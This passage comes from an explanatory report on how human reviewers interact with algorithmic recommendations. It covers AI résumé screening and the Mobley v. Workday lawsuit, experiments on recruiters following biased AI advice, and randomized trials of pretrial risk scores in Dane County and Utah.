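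Shared screening does not raise unemployment, at least where employers fill their vacancies either way, because the number of jobs is fixed. This argument answers the pymetrics findings less well. Hedden and Raghavan deliberately model hiring with no human stage, in which algorithms rank everyone and the top candidates get the jobs. Pymetrics applied a cut-off, and employers then chose among the people who passed, so the number who reached a recruiter was not fixed. In the example with three employers, 936 people reach at least one recruiter if the screens are independent, but only 600 do if they are shared.

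The reply also barely addresses who is harmed by the mistakes. If employers share a screen that underrates a qualified person, the error hurts that person's chances at every one of them. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a decent algorithm would respond when someone gains experience or credentials. A score based on stored game results cannot reflect those gains for up to 330 days, and long unemployment can itself make interviews harder to get.

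When the number of jobs is fixed, a recruiter who advances a rejected applicant takes the place from someone else. The benefit of human review is a second judgement that doesn't depend on the vendor's data, which should fill the same jobs with somewhat better candidates and keep one error from getting a person rejected repeatedly.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit on automated screening is against Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard.

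Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not apply to it because the law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers hand over the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools, Workday may be liable as their agent. A spreadsheet company would not be liable, even if an employer used its product to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

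Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know about the screening, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that no one would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it does not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. The disparate impact claim survived. Under this theory, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. A judge has to treat a plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, so she decided only that Workday could be liable if Mobley proved them.

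In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, open to people aged 40 and over who had applied since September 24, 2020. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a lenient standard, and its only direct effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software in that period, but this figure is not a count of rejections by AI. The collective covers only people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened and did not recommend.

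Workday also argued that its software made no recommendations, apparently because it could not reject anyone unless the employer was involved in some way. Lin replied that the claim was about taking part in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection. One of the tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and shows the employer a rating from "strong" to "low". A low rating could count as taking part even if a recruiter made the final choice. On this reasoning, adding a human reviewer does not by itself protect a vendor from the claim.

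On June 22, 2026, Lin again refused to dismiss the main claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Claims under California law can proceed because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there. A claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, can also proceed. The applicant in the opening example lost her interview because of such a gap. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology evaluates applicants only on their qualifications.

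More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to decertify it, which would leave members to sue individually. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

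Most job applications fail even without screening software. If employers rejected an applicant 97 times in 100 with the software and 95 times without it, the applicant would not notice the difference, but it would add 20,000 rejections across a million applications. Only statistics on many applicants can show whether the gap exists. No court has yet found that Workday's software disadvantaged any group. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics assessments, but the pymetrics study did not examine Workday's own software.

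The two also differ on pooling. Lin wrote that plaintiffs may rely on the overall effect of a common system, even if some employers show no disparity. A case against pymetrics on that basis would have started with a pooled ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

### Language models that grade résumés

An employer cannot tell from the pymetrics findings whether a language model would favour or disadvantage a particular group. The games did not collect names or colleges, whereas a résumé usually includes both, along with dates that suggest the applicant's age. Lin found it plausible that software could infer Mobley's race and age from his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

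An auditor can test for some kinds of bias by changing the name on a résumé and having the model grade it again. If the grade changes consistently with the race or sex that the name suggests, the name is affecting the grade. But a model could pass this test and still produce a disparity through its criteria. For example, a rule against employment gaps applies regardless of name but may reject more people who stopped work because of a disability. The auditor needs real applicants' results, by group and by position, to find that kind of disparity.

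Employers that use screening models from different vendors may still reject the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can happen, especially if the models share training data or are built on the same underlying model.

### What one file can show a reviewer

In the analyst job, the software rejected 60 of the 100 Black applicants, 20 more than it would have at the white applicants' rejection rate. A reviewer can't tell from the individual files which 20 those are. On opening one of the 60, the reviewer may find a qualified person and put the application through, or may find a plausible reason for the rejection. Either way, that file doesn't show that Black applicants pass the screen two thirds as often as white applicants. If the screen is based on games, the reviewer might see only a low score for planning or processing speed, with nothing about race to object to.

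Reading every rejected file would not necessarily remove the disparity. Suppose reviewers judge all 220 rejected applicants for the analyst job without regard to the software's recommendation, and advance one in ten from each group. The totals rise to 256 of 400 white applicants and 46 of 100 Black applicants, which raises the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.72 but still fails the four-fifths rule. To find the problem, somebody has to count results by group for each position, which requires data on race that many employers don't collect or share with their vendor. Reviewers can then use the count to decide which positions to examine.

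Repeated rejection is even harder to see from inside one company. A recruiter knows that the software rejected an applicant for this job, but not that it also rejected them at three other firms. In this case, only pymetrics had the records of all 156 employers.

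## What recruiters do when they review an AI recommendation

A recruiter who opens a rejected file often sees the software's recommendation next to it. A woman who left work to look after her parent, for example, might be labeled "not recommended". The recruiter can accept or overrule that label, and either choice can be a mistake. Experiments can show how far a recommendation changes people's choices by comparing people who saw it with people who did not. Field studies in companies are less controlled, but they can show who got a job and whether they stayed.

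### Advice from a fair AI and a discriminatory one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to give back.

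Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire, and earned more if the person they picked had done more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and earned more if the borrower gave back more. All of them saw the applicants' sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

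Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. They did not follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But this weak influence still changed the results. Participants without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, and the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women instead. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

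Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, because it was more accurate in the researchers' checks, at about 91 percent for hiring compared with 84.5 percent for the other AI.

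The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they rarely learned how their decisions turned out. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but a reviewer who works for the employer is unlikely to object to a filter the employer chose. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

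The experiment used five minutes of arithmetic to represent a job, which is a poor substitute, and nobody in it read a résumé or had to work with a bad hire. It also can't show what the same professionals would do with software they had used for months.

### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

People followed the recommendations much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans, who were recruited online and were not professional recruiters. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had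 to choose two men from one group and one from the other. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, signalled each man's race.

The researchers simulated the AI by deciding in advance which candidates to label as recommended, and varied how strongly the labels favoured one group. In the "severe" version, the simulated AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. For the "moderate" version, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, then used either those rates or the same rates in favour of the other group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

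| Recommendations shown | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One from each group | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% |

When the simulated AI was moderately biased, it favoured white candidates about 74 percent of the time, and participants did so 75 percent of the time. When it was severely biased, participants followed its recommendations in about 90 percent of cases, whichever group it favoured. For low-status jobs, they followed them in about 85 percent of cases.

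The four qualified candidates were equally good, and the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified man, so participants who followed its labels gave up nothing in quality. These figures therefore do not show whether anyone would have followed the AI if it had recommended a clearly worse candidate. Ties like these still matter in practice, because an employer with 800 qualified applicants for 20 jobs has to choose among people who look much alike. If a biased AI guides those choices, it could exclude most of one group without any single choice looking wrong.

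Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its influence. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percent less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the labels severely favoured the other group. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

Wilson and colleagues also tried an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, in this case race with social status. Employers sometimes use such tests in bias training. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by up to 13 percent. The evidence is weak, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. The test also appeared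 to shift choices in general, so the result does not show that it helps people resist a biased AI.

It is hard to say why people followed the AI so much more closely here than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The European participants were professionals with money at stake, and they knew which characteristics their AI used. The Americans had little time and had to choose among equally qualified candidates. Any of these differences could have contributed, so neither 55 percent nor 90 percent is a safe estimate of how often recruiters follow software at work.

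### Whether better software makes recruiters less careful

A recruiter who knows the software is usually right may think reading a candidate's file is a waste of time. Dell'Acqua (2022) built a simple model of this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter can accept the AI's advice or make the effort to check the file. A correct decision has a payoff of 1. Checking always reveals whether the candidate is good, but the effort reduces the payoff by C. The recruiter therefore checks only if, after the AI's advice, the probability that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter checks the file when that probability is between 20 and 80 percent and otherwise follows the AI's advice. A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in this middle range, so the recruiter checks fewer files and catches fewer of the remaining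 errors.

Suppose one AI is right about 75 of 100 candidates, and the recruiter reads carefully enough to catch 15 of its 25 errors, leaving ten. Another AI is right about 85, but its recruiter catches only three of the 15 errors, leaving 12. A better AI can lead to more errors in this way when it is good but imperfect, since an AI that never made mistakes would not need checking.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which the OECD had tested, so each decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right 100, 85 or 75 percent of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for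 accuracy.

Recruiters with AI were more accurate on average than those without it, and those with the perfect AI did best. But recruiters with the 75 percent AI did better than those with the 85 percent AI, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of that difference. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI also spent more time on each application and were less likely to follow the advice. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement over advice that was always right.

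The main result is less certain than its fame suggests. The gap between the 75 and 85 percent groups was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence. When decisions were counted only as right or wrong, the gap was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The task lasted about an hour and involved one measurable skill, so it cannot show how attention changes over months of ordinary work. The result is also not a good reason for employers to buy worse software, since they could try to keep recruiters attentive in other ways, such as stronger incentives.

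### AI interviews with a human decision

More recent field experiments have tested a different use of AI, in which it interviews applicants and a human recruiter evaluates the interviews. The interviews give the recruiter new evidence about each applicant, and some systems also provide a score.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screen to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter assessed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

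PSG's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, but 9.73 percent of applicants in the AI group got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent in the human group, an increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to start a job and stay for at least a month, so the recruiters had not simply become too lenient. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

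The recruiters scored the AI's interviews more generously than their own, but gave those scores less weight in the decision and relied more on applicants' language tests. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they also took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own. That doesn't look like the inattention Dell'Acqua found, perhaps because the recruiters had not taken part in the AI interviews and had no AI recommendation to accept.

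The experiment cannot show what human review contributed, because a human made the decision in every group. In the human group, recruiters assessed only the interviews they had conducted themselves, so some of the gain could come from having someone other than the interviewer assess the interview, which an employer could do without AI. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended.

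*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what recruiters do with extra information. Two of its authors work at micro1, the recruitment platform where the experiments took place. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four engineering jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned the applicants to two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's résumé and an automated résumé score, and the other also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone they shortlisted, without knowing which group had picked them.

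The manager passed 46 percent of the candidates chosen with the report and 29 percent of those chosen without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one to 34 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one junior position, the estimated difference was 20 points, but with even more uncertainty.

The recruiters with the report chose people with lower résumé scores but stronger skills in the interview, so they were willing to go against one automated score when they had better evidence. In the second experiment, about 21 percent of those who finished the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated them as not having. The AI's ratings may also be wrong, although an independent expert agreed with 96 percent of those in a small sample. The outcome was success in another interview, and the researchers did not observe job performance.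 About three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it.

### When recruiters overrule the software

Some of the best-known evidence against human discretion comes from an earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) explains in a review of the field that the study covered 15 service-sector companies that used a job test, and that managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. Human Resources Online reports that when managers hired applicants rated "yellow" by the test over available "green" applicants, the passed-over greens who were later hired for other openings stayed about 8 percent longer than the yellows. On average, managers were wrong to choose yellows over greens, though they presumably thought they had spotted something the test missed.

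Length of stay matters a great deal in service jobs with high turnover, but it may be a poor guide to whether managers should defer to a test when hiring for jobs where people do very different work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cautions that such studies do not show that less human discretion is always better.

Recruiters' judgements can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI separately score 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs. The recruiters' scores changed with the time of day. A good or bad first answer affected their scores for later answers, and their ratings tended to cluster. The AI had none of these problems, and the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores would have been over ten percentage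 points higher.

A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or held a senior one. But these outcomes don't show how well the applicants did their jobs. The AI's vendor supplies most of the largest American companies, so some applicants may have got jobs partly because the same AI had scored them highly elsewhere. The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the study compared them with the AI but didn't test the two together.

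Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025), in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, found even more variation. They asked 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two candidates for each of ten vacancies, and compared the choices with those of AI agents built on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. A mixture of about 89 percent random choices and 11 percent AI-like choices best described the recruiters' decisions. But the researchers had matched the candidates on education, experience and age, so there was often little reason to prefer either one, and disagreeing with the AI was not necessarily an error.

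*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence for human discretion. It examines 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they start, which they can use or skip.

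Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a version of the impact ratio, women's selection rate divided by men's. Recruiters who skipped the AI's list and searched on their own had a ratio of 0.813. Contacting the AI's top-ranked candidates automatically would have given 0.699. When recruiters used the list and then searched for more candidates, the ratio was 0.854, the most balanced of the three.

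Recruiters chose when to use the list, which weakens that comparison. The AI's top-ranked candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't. Recruiters therefore used the list on vacancies where the AI's picks were already somewhat more balanced, and this could explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854.

A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the people they picked from it had a ratio of 0.791, well above the AI's 0.710, and the people they found in their own later searches had a ratio of 0.876. The mix of vacancies cannot explain why the recruiters' selections were more balanced. It is unclear how they achieved this, since the search results hide names, photos and sex. The ratio compares women and men across the whole database, regardless of occupation. Jobindex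 also does not know whom the companies eventually hired, so the data cannot show whether the recruiters improved the selection in other ways.

None of these studies randomly assigned real applicants to be assessed by a recruiter alone, software alone or both together, and then measured how well the people hired performed at work. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a trial registered in August, should provide some of this evidence. It randomly varies whether an employer uses AI to help evaluate applicants' CVs, and tracks the performance of the people the employer hires.

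### Copied errors, added errors and corrections

The rate at which recruiters agree with the software is a poor measure of how well they check it, though discussions of human review often use it that way. It doesn't separate cases where a recruiter copies an error by accepting a wrong recommendation, adds an error by overruling a right one, or corrects an error by overruling a wrong one.

Suppose the software labels 1,000 applicants and gets 150 wrong. Two recruiters each review all 1,000 and overrule the software 80 times, so each agrees with it 92 percent of the time.

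| | Errors copied | Errors added | Errors corrected | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter A | 130 | 60 | 20 | 190 |
| Recruiter B | 90 | 20 | 60 | 110 |

Recruiters A and B differ only in the quality of their overrides. Recruiter A's overrides leave the employer worse off than using the software alone, while Recruiter B's remove more than a quarter of the errors.

The Washington experiment is strong evidence that people copy an AI's bias when candidates are otherwise equal. Because no candidate was better than the others, it cannot show how often people copy an AI's mistakes about ability. At the 15 companies in Hoffman's study, managers added more errors than they corrected, judging by how long hires stayed. Jobindex's recruiters corrected part of an imbalance. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants adopted some of the generic AI's bias and also overrode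 the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

Each problem needs a different response. Asking recruiters to judge an applicant before they see the label might reduce copying, but it would not address their own prejudices. Limiting overrides would prevent some of the errors recruiters introduce, but it would also block some of their corrections. To correct more of the software's errors, recruiters probably need evidence that it did not have or use. Recruiters at micro1 had such evidence when they could see an interview report as well as a résumé score.

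Because of selective labels, an employer's records show only some of these errors. The employer may be able to check a recruiter's decision to advance someone the software rejected, but not a decision to turn down someone the software recommended.

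## What judges do with pretrial risk scores

Courts have the same gap in their records as employers, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random, and a few have let researchers decide at random which cases come with a risk score. Bail researchers can therefore measure what human judgment and risk scores add to each other better than most hiring researchers can. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two thirds of American jurisdictions used a pretrial risk assessment tool.

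### How the Public Safety Assessment works

By 2020, dozens of jurisdictions, including three entire states, had adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to develop the PSA as a tool that would work anywhere in the country and would not require an interview with the defendant. It is a simple points formula that a clerk could work out by hand, not a language model.

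A court employee first looks up nine facts about the defendant. One is age, and the others concern the current charge and criminal record, such as a pending case, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The formula does not use race or sex.

To score the risk of missing court, the formula gives a defendant one point for a charge already pending at the time of the arrest, one for any earlier conviction and one for a missed court date more than two years ago. A single missed date in the past two years adds two points, and more than one adds four. The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. Someone with an old conviction and one recent missed date has three points and scores a 4. A similar formula gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a third determines whether the report carries a warning flag for violence.

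A local table, the Decision Making Framework, then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release on a signature, release with supervision or cash bail. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table to reflect its laws, resources and tolerance for risk. The same defendant can therefore get different recommendations in two counties.

In some courts, a pretrial officer can disagree with the software's recommendation before the judge rules. The mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied uses its own points-based score instead of the PSA, and its officers could recommend an override if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judge could reject the officer's recommendation as well as the software's. Judges overrode 12 percent of the software's recommendations to release and 54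 percent of its recommendations to detain.

### The gains in a simulation

Much of the optimism about bail scores comes from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases and simulated using it to decide whom to release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that using the model would have cut crime, which here mostly meant missing court, by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people jailed. Alternatively, up to 41.9 percent fewer people could have been jailed with the same level of crime. These gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

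The gains were possible because judges were poor at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. The extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest end. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their habits more consistently.

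Judges may also use less of the file than they think. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes British research in which a few facts, considered in a fixed order, accounted for judges' bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older American study in which judges said they weighed many factors, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm take over only the decisions where judges made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to let it make every decision depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

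### Why courts saw smaller gains

In the simulation, the model made the decisions, but real judges can ignore a score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined reforms in Kentucky, which used risk scores for bail, and Virginia, which used them for sentencing. Both reforms aimed to keep low-risk people out of jail. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, they report that the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants but had little effect on judges' decisions. Some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

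When judges in Virginia departed from the score, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, and the score influenced judges less over time. If automation bias had been the main problem, judges would probably have relied on the score more as they got used to it.

Judges have a reason to be stricter than a score recommends, since their mistakes come to light only when they are lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if a release goes wrong.

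### The randomized trial in Dane County

The first randomized trial of a risk score in real bail hearings ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It covered people still in custody at their first hearing, where a judicial officer called a commissioner decides on bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even.

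In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record. The experiment therefore tested what the PSA added to an ordinary hearing.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports in its final results that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. The effect is visible among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest.

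| Decision when the new-arrest score was 5 | Commissioner saw the PSA | Commissioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no measurable effect on later outcomes. A new arrest or citation followed in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial fairness.

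They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself barely affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail. If the PSA changed 60 decisions in every 1,000, and 5 percent of those defendants responded to bail, only three people would behave differently, an effect too small for a trial of this size to detect.

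The county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, without waiting for these results. The final report came out four years later. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced the change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Did the commissioners make fewer mistakes?

The rearrest rate could stay the same even if judges made better decisions about some defendants and mistakes about others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues looked for both in 1,891 cases from the trial's first year (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). They counted two kinds of mistake: requiring only a signature to release someone who then misbehaved, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

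Selective labels hide the second kind of mistake, but the randomization helps. Imagine that a coin flip splits defendants into two groups of 1,000, so about the same number in each would miss court if everyone went free. The commissioner releases 150 people who then miss court in the first group and 140 in the second. The commissioner must therefore have required bail from ten more people in the second group who would have missed court. If that group has 20 more bail orders, the other ten were unnecessary. The researchers still don't know how many mistakes the commissioner made in either group, but they know the difference.

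By this method, the PSA did not significantly reduce either kind of mistake. Decisions matched its recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when commissioners had not seen it and about 76 percent when they had. When the decisions differed from the recommendation, they were usually more lenient.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the county had followed every PSA recommendation, it would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often, especially from non-white defendants. Whether that is worse overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a missed court date. If it is at least 1.63 times as bad, the evidence favours the commissioners' decisions. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

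### A larger trial in Utah

Utah judges make the first bail decision without a hearing, so they don't hear from the defendant or the lawyers. They see the charges, the officer's account of the arrest and any criminal record they choose to look up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a trial in four Utah counties, in which judges saw the PSA for a random half of defendants.

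Here the PSA's recommendations were far more lenient than the judges' decisions. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases. Judges granted it in 18 percent of cases when they had not seen the PSA and in 24 percent when they had. Even when they had seen it, judges refused about 72 percent of its recommendations for release. In Dane County, the recommendations had been stricter than the commissioners' decisions. Both places used the same scoring formula, so the difference must come from the local tables, the judges and the defendants.

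The PSA seems to have been useful for predicting new arrests in Utah. Among defendants whom judges released without seeing it, 9.8 percent of those the PSA would have recommended for release were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.4 percent of the others.

Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know both what a defendant will do if released, which a risk score estimates, and whether bail would change that, which even an accurate score doesn't show. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and some would be arrested either way. Cash bail prevents some others from offending and makes others more likely to offend, for instance if they lose their jobs while in jail. A judge cannot tell from a high score whether bail would prevent an offence or make one more likely.

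Whether decisions in the Utah data were better with the PSA therefore depends on one's values. Decisions made with it generally rate better if one considers cash bail very harmful in itself, because judges who saw the PSA imposed it less often. With other values, the comparison can be ambiguous or favor decisions made without the PSA.

### The judges who beat the score

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues measured how well individual judges overrode a score. Their data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges usually decided from a written report before the video hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

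Judges differ in strictness as well as skill, so comparing their raw results would be unfair. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see few of them fail, meaning miss court or have a new arrest. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 fail. The researchers estimate how many would have failed if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the estimate is 11, the judge's overrides led to an estimated three more failures. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but releases more or fewer people would match the algorithm in this comparison.

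On this measure, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure is very uncertain.

The estimates also suggest that much of the detention achieved little. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent failed. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have failed. For every 1,000 defendants, then, the judges detained 170 people and prevented about 15 failures, reducing the total from an estimated 147 to about 132.

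The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode the score about equally often and had similar experience, politics and legal training. Only a career in law enforcement clearly predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

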